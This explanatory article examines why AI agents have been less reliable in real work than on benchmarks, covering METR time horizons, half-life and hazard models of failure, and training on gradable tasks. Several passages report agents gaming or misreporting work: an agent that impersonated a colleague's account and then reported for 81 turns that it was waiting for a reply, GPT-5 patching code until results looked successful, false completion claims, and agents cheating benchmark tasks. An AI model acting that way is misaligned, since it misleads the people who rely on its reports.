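# Why AI agents have been less reliable in real work than on benchmarks

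## Agents, benchmarks and what reliability means

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions over many steps, instead of giving a single reply as a chatbot does. To fix a broken program, for example, an agent opens the program's files, changes them and reruns the program, repeating this until it works or something stops the attempt. Programmers took up agents first, and companies now also use them for customer support, research and office work. Developers and outside testers measure agents mainly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic marking. Agents have improved very fast on benchmarks, but in ordinary work they have been less dependable than their scores suggest. People disagree about how large that gap is and what causes it, partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

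### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file or send an email, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next. The software around it, called the scaffold, provides tools to run commands, read files or search the web, keeps a record of what has happened so far, and calls the model in a loop. Many engineers call this software the "harness" instead. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary, uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but notes that usage varies. The difference matters mostly to people who train models, and "scaffold" can cover both.

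*Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. A program that calls a model several times is a workflow if a programmer set the steps in advance, and an agent if the model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. An agent can therefore take on a job whose steps nobody could list beforehand, but its mistakes are also harder to predict, and an early mistake can spoil the steps that build on it.

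Anthropic's developer documentation illustrates the loop with a small repair. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of login code. (Tests are short programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should.) The scaffold sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and sends back the result, which is three failures. In the next round, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file, and the scaffold supplies them. The model then writes a change to auth.ts and requests the tests again, and this time all three pass. In the fourth round, it requests no tools and reports that the bug is fixed. The job ends there because the loop runs only as long as the model keeps requesting tools.

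*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's agent, appends each tool's output to the text that the model reads on the next pass through the loop. Four passes add little text, but an agent may call tools hundreds of times on one request, and a model can read only a limited amount at once, known as its context window. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold replaces the older material with a summary. Anthropic warns developers that this summary may leave out a specific instruction from early in the job.

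The model's output also determines when the job is over. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops working on an ordinary request when it "judges it has completed the task" or needs more context. An agent's closing message that it has finished can therefore be false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, gives the example of an agent that reports it has booked a flight. The agent has succeeded only if the database holds a reservation.

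### What a benchmark measures

An agent benchmark consists of fixed tasks, a clean environment, an automatic check and an average score. In SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, each task is a real problem report from a popular Python project. The agent receives the report and a copy of the code, then changes the code to fix the problem. A program runs the project's tests, and the attempt passes only if the tests that failed before now pass and no others have broken. The score is the share of tasks solved. As Anthropic points out, it measures the model together with its scaffold, the software around it, so the same model may do better or worse with a different scaffold.

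This design makes results easier to compare. Anthropic advises people who write such tasks to make sure that two experts, working separately, would agree on whether an attempt passed, and that the task description makes clear everything the check looks for. These rules are sensible for a test, but a check that follows them can still give the wrong result. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was once marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. The larger problem is that the rules exclude much of what people do at work.

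Inside a company, the same login repair might start with a message from a manager saying that customers keep getting logged out and asking someone to sort it out. Nobody has said whether that means longer sessions, a clearer error message or finding a bug. The line of code that seems to be at fault was added because of a security complaint two years ago, which a few colleagues remember but nobody wrote down. The team that builds the phone app relies on the current behaviour and would have to agree to a change. Halfway through the work, an outside service changes its data format. One possible fix involves deleting stored records, and there is no recent backup to restore if that turns out to be wrong. There is no hidden set of tests to check the result, so someone has to judge it, perhaps weeks later, by whether the complaints have stopped.

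METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, acknowledges that its tasks differ from work of this sort. It publishes the best-known measure of agents' progress, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an agent on these tasks to a new hire or freelance contractor with little context, rather than to an employee who knows the project. It adds that most jobs involve other people and standards of success that no algorithm can score.

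The task in the login story is messy but not necessarily long, since messiness and length are separate properties. A long-horizon task is one coherent piece of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones and which would take a skilled person hours or more. On METR's account, a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its model case is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Long tasks can still be clean. Translating a large program into another programming language might take a person months, but a full set of tests can check every stage. A ten-minute reply to an angry client has no answer key. Evidence that agents can do long work therefore does not show that they can do open-ended work.

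Robust agency is the ability to do long, loosely specified work in open conditions with failures so rare that nobody has to check each run. An agent can fall well short of this high standard and still be very useful.

### Capability, reliability and deployment

Someone who says that an agent can reconcile a company's accounts may mean that it has done so at least once, perhaps on the fifth try, which is a claim about capability. They may mean that it gets the accounts right every month, which is a claim about reliability. Or they may mean that the finance department lets it do the job unsupervised, which is a claim about deployment. For the first two, testers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

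An agent that succeeds only some of the time can still be useful if its results are easy to check. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can run an agent a hundred times and keep the one proof that passes. But an agent handling a customer's refund request gets only one attempt, so it needs to be reliable.

An average score does not settle whether an agent is reliable. Imagine two agents that each score 70% on a hundred tasks. One solves the same seventy every time and never solves the other thirty. The other solves any given task seven times out of ten. After some experience with the steady agent, its owner can hand over the seventy tasks and stop watching, but there is no task on which the erratic agent can be left alone. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make this complaint about standard benchmarks and propose to measure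 reliability separately. They borrow from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where engineers have long treated it as several properties and not one:

- Consistency: the agent does the same thing when it meets the same task again.
- Robustness: it copes when a tool times out, a database returns its columns in a new order, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".
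- Predictability: its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.
- Safety: when it does fail, the harm stays within bounds.

Predictability may matter most for anyone hoping to save labour. If an agent gets 95 jobs in 100 right but nothing shows which five are wrong, a person has to check all 100. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* describes how the person who must check everything becomes the bottleneck. Safety is a separate concern, because an average counts a badly formatted date and a deleted database as one failure each. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Few people would hold a programming assistant to that standard, but it shows how far a score in whole percentage points is from the figures engineers use when a failure could kill.

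Rabanser and colleagues also stress that reliability and capability can vary separately, so a system with modest capabilities may be highly reliable within its limits, while a highly capable one may not be.

People decide how closely to supervise a deployed agent, and the scaffold usually has a setting for this. In Anthropic's software, a developer can have the agent ask for approval before it uses certain tools, let it edit files freely, or switch approvals off, which the company recommends only in isolated environments. An organisation's choice depends partly on how reliable the agent is, but also on how much harm a mistake would do, who would answer for it, how hard the work is to check, and whether anyone has revisited the setting since the last model came out. Software firms review the code of experienced human programmers too. Close supervision is therefore only weak evidence that an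 agent is unreliable.

### The puzzle in December 2026

Benchmark scores have risen so fast that testers struggle to keep up. In May 2026 METR warned that its set of tasks could no longer give reliable estimates above sixteen hours, and in November it introduced much longer tasks. Agents also do a great deal of real work, especially in software. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that every department of the company, including Legal and Recruiting, now uses Codex as its main AI tool. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

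OpenAI sells these agents and has every reason to describe them well. Yet OpenAI says in the same announcement that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Some of this is about who ought to decide, whatever the agents can do. Still, OpenAI has early access to the best agents and a strong motive to trust them, and it has kept people in charge of the parts of research that call for judgement even though the agents score so well.

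Perhaps agents are capable but unreliable. On this view, benchmarks measure their capability fairly, but an agent that succeeds at a job one day may fail without warning at the same job the next day, or at a slightly reworded version of it, so people have to supervise it. Rabanser and colleagues hold a version of this view, arguing that improving capability does not automatically improve reliability. If they are right, the inconsistency should appear even on clean tasks when each task is run many times.

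The benchmarks may instead measure the wrong thing. An agent could perform consistently on test tasks and still do badly in an office, because the tests cover only well-defined work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that testers who need a mechanical verdict of success or failure end up selecting clear-cut tasks, and that the scores then overstate what agents can do elsewhere. Training methods could widen the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and receives a reward for success. This works best where a program can check the answer, which also makes a task easy to include in a benchmark. Agents may therefore have improved most on the tasks where improvement is easiest to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review said the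 central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. If this explanation is right, the same agents should perform worse when they get vague instructions, or when a person marks the work instead of a program.

Another possibility is that the agents are good enough and organisations are slow to adopt them. Managers have to redesign jobs, settle who is liable for errors and give software access to systems they have spent years locking down. Habit also plays a part. For the first few months after OpenAI released Codex, its own staff kept using ChatGPT as their default AI tool, though few people had easier access to Codex. But Codex was improving over the same period, so they may have had good reason not to switch sooner. Most evidence about adoption is ambiguous in this way. A clearer sign of slowness would be a firm that had tested an agent on its own work, found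 it good enough by its own standards, and still had someone check every line.

The three readings are compatible, and each may be true of different jobs, but they lead to different expectations. The gap could close without better models if organisations are the cause, but it could persist through several generations of models with ever higher scores if the agents are unreliable.

There are several kinds of evidence, all of them partial. Theory gives reasons to expect failures to accumulate in long or open-ended work, but doesn't establish how fast. Benchmarks and controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but only under tidy conditions. Having people judge finished work is closer to real use, but it is slow and expensive. AI companies' usage records cover a vast amount of real work, but the companies choose what to publish. Field experiments and surveys cover ordinary workplaces, but usually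 lag behind the newest models. Case reports show that something can happen but don't establish how often, and forecasts are only as good as the other evidence they are based on.

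## Theories of why long, open-ended work is harder

### How small errors compound

If an agent has to get every step of a job right, its chance of finishing falls as the job gets longer, even if it is good at single steps. If it gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. At 99% per step, an agent finishes a ten-step job about 90% of the time and a hundred-step job about 37% of the time.

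By the same calculation, an agent that finishes a thousand-step task 90% of the time can fail on only about one step in 9,500. A test of a few hundred single steps could not distinguish that agent from one that fails ten times as often. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% also barely shows on a short test, but it raises the success rate over a hundred steps from 37% to 61%.

Agents often recover from mistakes that the argument above treats as fatal. A programming agent that breaks something may see the error message on its next step and fix it. If an agent makes a mistake on one step in a hundred but fixes nine in ten of them, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and its chance of success over a hundred steps rises from 37% to about 90%. That chance still falls as the task gets longer, and is back to 37% over a thousand steps. A reliable check on the finished work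 helps more, because an agent that can tell the result is wrong and undo what it did may keep trying until the work passes or time runs out.

The bleak figures therefore depend on three assumptions: steps fail independently, every step is necessary, and nothing gets repaired. How many steps are necessary depends on the job. A market report can still be useful with a clumsy paragraph, but a payment with one wrong digit in the account number may go to a stranger. If slips come in bunches rather than independently, because one misreading of the instructions leads to twenty wrong steps, more runs will have no slips at all for the same average error rate, so long jobs will succeed more often than p^n suggests. If steps get harder as a job goes on, perhaps because the agent has more material to keep track of, long jobs will succeed less often.

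*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models' results with the formula. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but the model completed only 22.2%. The paper suggests that agents persist in a mistake instead of recovering from it. This cannot fully explain the shortfall, because p^n already assumes that no mistake is repaired. Either the steps in the long tasks were harder or agents repaired fewer of their mistakes there. Across all ten models, however, average success was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% or so that the formula predicts from the short-task average.

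However, agents sometimes fail to repair an error even when they have evidence of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But a sample of failures leaves out every run that an agent rescued, so it can't be used to estimate the repair rate required for the calculation.

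### The half-life model

Steps are awkward to count. Opening a file might be one step or part of a larger one, and two agents may take very different numbers of steps to do the same job. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, avoided the problem by measuring a task in the time a person would need for it, as METR does in its time horizons. The model has a single assumption, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in each human-minute of the task, whatever it has done so far. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so an agent has a half-life too: the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If T50 is that length, the chance of completing a task of length t is

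S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains why an agent with a one-day time horizon cannot simply do a day's work twice to complete a two-day task.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate p, which is T50 × log2(1/p). The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. Someone who needs work done right 99 times in 100 could delegate only very short tasks to this agent, even though its headline figure is a full working day.

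Under this model, agents can still become highly reliable. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate, including 99%. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, as METR then estimated, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. On this account, the gap between benchmarks and dependable work is largely a delay, which faster progress would shorten.

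#### A test on GPT-5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since replaced, can be used to test the half-life model. METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizons at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. From the 137-minute figure, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, which is well above METR's estimate but within its margin of error. tdko, a user of the forum LessWrong, posted the 95% confidence intervals, which run from 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and from 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon.

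METR uses a different curve, a logistic curve in the logarithm of time:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β).

The extra number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's two figures for GPT-5 imply a β of about 0.81. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as T50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where T50 is the horizon at 50% success. For GPT-5 at 99%, this formula gives about half a minute, while the half-life model gives about two minutes. The two models agree at 50% but differ by a factor of four at 99%, and there are no direct measurements at 99% to show which is more accurate.

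The 25-minute figure may be too low. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too shallow and had generally lowered the 80% horizons. It also found that a few surprising failures on very easy tasks can flatten a curve, and that other reasonable ways of fitting the curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's older data with a different procedure and found a β of 1.110 for GPT-5, a slope that removes most of the disagreement with the half-life model.

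| Curve, starting from 137 minutes at 50% | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 44 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Logistic curve through METR's two figures | 25 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Logistic curve with Zhao's slope | 39 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

So GPT-5 does not refute the half-life model, and the apparent failure of the model's prediction may be due more to how the curve was fitted than to how the agent behaves. The 50% horizon used as the starting point is also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes after re-estimating it on a larger set of tasks. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and one broken task could distort the result. The seven minutes in the eight-hour example is therefore an extrapolation, and other curves that fit the same data would give quite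 different numbers.

### Whether failure becomes more or less likely during a task

The half-life model makes the strong assumption that an agent still on track is as likely to fail in the last minute of a task as in the first. The risk might instead be higher early on, when the agent may have misunderstood the job, and fall once it gets going. Or it might rise as the work piles up and the agent loses track.

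Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds one number, the shape, to the half-life model. A shape of 1 means the failure rate stays constant during the task, and a shape below 1 means it falls. Every AI model had a shape below 1, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9. People attempting the same tasks had a shape of about 0.37, so their failure rate appeared to fall much faster. Newer AI models had lower failure rates overall, but their shapes were no closer to the human one.

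This persuaded Ord to withdraw the assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he points out that if the rate falls, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. High-reliability horizons are therefore even shorter than that model predicts. A Weibull curve through METR's two original figures for GPT-5 has a shape parameter of about 0.67 and a 99% horizon of about 14 seconds. Weibull and logistic curves can differ more when fitted to all the data. Ord gives a case in which the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the logistic figure, and concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain". Better statistics will not resolve this uncertainty soon. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven, and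 estimated that telling the two apart at failure rates near one in ten thousand would take more than 10,000 tasks.

The failure rate can appear to fall as tasks go on even if it is constant within each task. If half the tasks of every length were easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half were hard, with a half-life of one hour, an agent's success rate would be 28% lower on one-hour tasks than on very short ones. It would be only 7% lower on eleven-hour tasks than on ten-hour tasks, because by ten hours the agent would already have failed nearly all the hard ones. Ord had raised this possibility in 2025, and added that pooling people of different ability could make the human failure rate appear to fall in the same way.

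Zhao proves that any logistic curve with a β of 1 or less could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or even a rising one. Tasks do differ a great deal. Among those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and never succeeded on another third. If every task had the same half-life, GPT-5 would have had roughly even odds on each.

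Running the same task twice helps to separate the two explanations because it keeps the task's difficulty fixed. If every task has a constant failure rate, the chance that an agent succeeds in both runs equals its chance of succeeding once on tasks twice as long. If double successes are more common than that, the failure rate must be rising as the agent works. Zhao found signs of a rising rate in all five frontier models in METR's older data, and in three of the five that could be tested in the newer data. When the analysis of the newer data included only tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of ten frontier models showed this pattern. Zhao also describes an anonymous paper under review that independently found rising rates in METR's data using a related method.

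Both results depend on the assumption that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task, and Zhao shows that this can be false. In experiments, two small open models did worse on the same opening steps of an arithmetic task when the task was longer. Without that assumption, the repeated runs suggest only that difficulty grows faster than human working time, and they don't show what happens within a run.

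The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Within the range, an agent's failure rate per human-minute will appear to drop as tasks get longer, because the extra minutes add no difficulty. GPT-5's original 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this range, where a small change in the success rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

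METR's data therefore do not settle how the chance of failure changes over the course of a task. If most failures come early, a supervisor could check the agent's plan and then let it work alone. If the chance of failure grows as the work goes on, it would be better to break the work into short pieces and start each one afresh. Doing this removed the extra errors in Zhao's arithmetic task, but each piece there began from an intermediate result known to be correct. In an office, someone would have to check each intermediate result first.

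### Training on work that can be graded

Compounding doesn't explain why an agent would mishandle a ten-minute reply to an angry client, which has few steps. Another explanation is based on how developers train agents. Reinforcement learning needs many marked attempts, so the marking has to be cheap and quick as well as correct. Fixing a sorting function is ideal, since the tests run in seconds and the model can try thousands of times. A plan to reorganise a sales team is very hard to train on, because its results take a year to arrive, nobody can rerun that year with a different plan, and the managers may still disagree about whether it worked.

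Another theory is that long tasks are harder for agents because they are harder to train on. If a task takes an agent a day, a day of computing produces only one score to learn from. A failing score also gives little indication of which of several hundred choices was wrong. Developers can get far more feedback from the same amount of computing by using short tasks, or long ones that a program can score in stages.

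If skills learned this way carry over only weakly to judgement, agents will become excellent at building what a specification describes but remain mediocre at deciding what to build. METR's time horizons would then overstate the agents' abilities, because every task in METR's set was scored automatically, as Ord noted when introducing the half-life model.

The most striking support comes from very long programming jobs. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, describes agents that have written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run) and ported a giant game. These jobs would have taken people weeks or months, and all of them had very clear specifications. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. If length were the main obstacle, agents should have failed at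 these jobs long before they failed at short office tasks.

A programmer commenting under tdko's posts gives a smaller example of what training for a final score might do. When a request rested on a false assumption, such as asking for information to appear at a point where it did not yet exist, GPT-5 would keep changing the code until the result looked like success "if you squint", whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stopped and asked. The programmer preferred to be asked, but guessed that stopping would lower an agent's benchmark score. This is one person's impression of two old models, and nobody outside the companies can say whether training caused the difference. But a program that scores only the end state gives no credit for a good question, so training against it would do little to teach an agent to ask one.

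One reply is that AI has also improved outside the subjects where work can be graded best. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, although the time horizons differed widely. This could be because skills carry over, with some fields further behind than others, or because developers found ways to train in those fields directly. The trends alone therefore cannot show that skills transfer.

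Developers can also make more kinds of work gradable by having specialists list what a good legal memo or design document contains and a second model grade attempts against the list. If this works, the boundary between checkable work and work that requires judgement only reflects how much work developers have made gradable so far. But the agent learns to satisfy whoever or whatever does the grading, so if the list omits tact, a tactless memo can get full marks.

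A sceptic could also question the evidence of a gap. METR has found that agents score much lower when people judge whether the work is usable than when a program checks it, but people also notice problems the tests don't cover, such as missing documentation or odd names. Work by human contractors would lose marks under this stricter standard too, so the drop supports the theory only to the extent that it is larger for agents than for people with the same brief.

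### Context and learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in 2025 that the main thing agents lack is the ability to learn on the job. Employees are useful less for their raw intelligence than for the knowledge of the workplace, awareness of past mistakes, and many small improvements in method that they build up over months. A language model's training normally ends before a customer uses it. Unless somebody saves notes for it, an agent that closes a company's accounts in March will have learned nothing from that work when it closes them again in April.

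The argument contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that agents lack information that workers have. A bookkeeper knows that a certain supplier sends every invoice twice and that the finance director hates late corrections, and an agent that hasn't been told will get both wrong. The second is that, even with every fact written down, the agent may not get faster and surer with practice as the bookkeeper does.

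METR measures agents' time horizons against newcomers, and an experienced employee who already knows the context would usually need less time. A task that METR counts as eight hours might take an insider three, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot be expected to do what an insider does in a day. This part of the gap comes from the comparison with newcomers and would exist even if agents were perfectly reliable.

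An agent can get some of the missing information by searching old messages, reading the project's documents and keeping a file of lessons for next time, and it reads much faster than a new employee. These methods help with anything that somebody wrote down. They help less in cases like the login repair, where only a few colleagues remembered why a line of code was there. An agent could ask those colleagues, but it would first have to notice that something might be missing. Notes also have to be short enough for the model to read alongside the job itself, and somebody has to decide what goes into them before knowing what will matter.

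The claim about skill is harder to assess. METR's measurements show that the half-life can lengthen without a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability of a model to go on learning after its release. On the same enlarged set of tasks, the 50% horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released half a year later, and neither model depended on such a breakthrough. *Agent Economics*, a forum essay, therefore overstates the claim when it holds that a longer half-life requires that breakthrough, which it mentions estimates put 5 to 20 years away. These results don't refute Patel's argument, because METR designs its tasks to need no history. An agent could complete all of them and still know no more about the company it works for in its second year than on its first day.

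Agents may also need less practice than people do. In the first few months, a new accountant learns much that a model already has from its training, such as the tax rules and the usual methods for reconciling two ledgers. An agent still has to learn what is specific to one workplace. Notes can replace experience only to the extent that this knowledge can be written down, which probably varies from job to job.

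### What would tell the theories apart

The compounding theory, unlike its rivals, predicts that agents will fail more often on longer jobs even when the jobs are of the same kind, are equally easy to check, and require equally little local knowledge. Under the half-life model, an agent that completes 80% of such jobs will complete 64% of those twice as long. If the errors are random, an agent that repeats one job many times should also fail at different points, and sometimes succeed.

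If training is the cause, length should matter less than how easily a program can grade the work. An agent would successfully port a large program, which would take a person months, but write a poor one-page recommendation on whether the port was worth doing. It should also fail at the same things on every attempt, because it never learned the skills they require. The gap would narrow first in fields where developers find a good way to grade attempts, even if the work stays as long.

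If agents fail because they lack context, the same agent should do much better on the same job when it is given the project's history. The history should not help that much if the cause is random slips or an untrained skill. If agents also can't learn on the job, the history will help only once. An agent's fiftieth month-end close would be no better than its fifth, and the agent would compare well with a temp but less well with someone who has worked in the department for ten years.

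The browser and the compiler suggest that length is not the only obstacle, but they fit both the compounding theory and the training theory. Tests are useful for training agents and also let agents find their own mistakes as they work, so either theory can explain success on jobs that have tests. An experimenter could distinguish between the theories by giving agents a long programming job and withholding the tests until the end, then using them only to mark the result. Success should fall sharply if agents manage long jobs because they keep finding and fixing errors, but most of the ability should remain if they manage because they have practised so much work of this kind. The comparison would be imperfect, because a good agent writes some tests of its own.

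## Benchmark trends: task length, and how far the scores can be trusted

Theories of why agents fail rely heavily on METR's time horizons, and so does the public impression of how fast agents are improving. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 to understand why agents could not "reliably handle even relatively low-skill, computer-based work like remote executive assistance" (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025), even though AI capabilities were clearly rising fast. METR thought agents had more trouble stringing many steps together than doing single steps, so it measured them by the length of the tasks they could finish.

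### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the method, used 170 of them. In a typical very short task, which takes a person three seconds, the agent identifies the shell script among four files with names like run.sh and run.txt. In a nine-minute task, it finds and fixes an error in the input files for a molecular simulation. In a task of just under an hour, it writes a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. Seven machine-learning tasks take eight hours each, and the longest task takes about thirty hours.

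METR then hires people to do the tasks and times them. They are professionals in software, machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks outside the very shortest group succeeded, and the researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

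To test an agent, METR first tries out scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks and picks one that suits the model. It then runs the agent several times on every task in the main set. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR later settled on six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, such as how much faster a program became, a run succeeds when it reaches a threshold based on human performance. Some tasks are variations on a single theme, so METR gives each task in a large family of variations less weight.

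METR then fits the logistic curve described earlier to the task lengths and the agent's success rate on each task. The curve falls from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. Because both come from the fitted curve, an agent can have a two-hour horizon without having attempted a task of exactly two hours. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

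METR repeats the calculation 10,000 times with random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs, and uses the spread of the results to calculate a confidence interval. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but it treats the human times as exact.

### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a twelve-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works on it. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write a program in one go. If an agent spends all week on a task that a programmer could finish in an hour, the task still counts as one hour.

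A horizon also applies only to the kinds of task METR tested, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent that can do a day's programming may therefore fail at a ten-minute task in another field.

METR warns that its human times are those of newcomers, who can be much slower than people who know the code. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between about half an hour and an hour and a half. So an agent with an eight-hour horizon may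 save an experienced employee only that much time, and only on the roughly half of such jobs that it completes.

### From two seconds to a working week

The 2025 paper found that horizons grew exponentially, from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. They doubled about every 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate.

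Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs. An older version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, but the results suggest that horizons grew partly because agents got better at recovering from mistakes, which the simplest compounding argument leaves out.

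In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the marking had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
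|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The new tasks made progress look faster, cutting the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. This happened because estimates for old models went down and those for recent models went up. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. For models since 2024 alone, the doubling time was 89 days. An analyst could therefore get a doubling time of three months or seven from METR's work, depending on the starting year and the version of the tasks.

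The intervals in the table widen at the end because METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the agents to fail. To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks near that length and beyond it. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the available tasks, so the data could hardly distinguish a horizon of one working day from a horizon of eight working days. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the essay mentioned earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra advised against taking the twelve-hour estimate literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that no figure above sixteen hours was reliable.

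METR responded on November 20, 2026, with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on an updated task set with much longer tasks added. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that relies on The Information, gives the main results: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

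That pace is a doubling about every 110 days, which lies between the two recent estimates from Time Horizon 1.1. Adding far longer tasks thus left the trend roughly unchanged, which is some evidence that it was not an accident of the older task set. Press reports comparing the new figure with the original chart gave the chart's doubling time as four months, but it was seven. Four months matches the later estimate for models since 2023.

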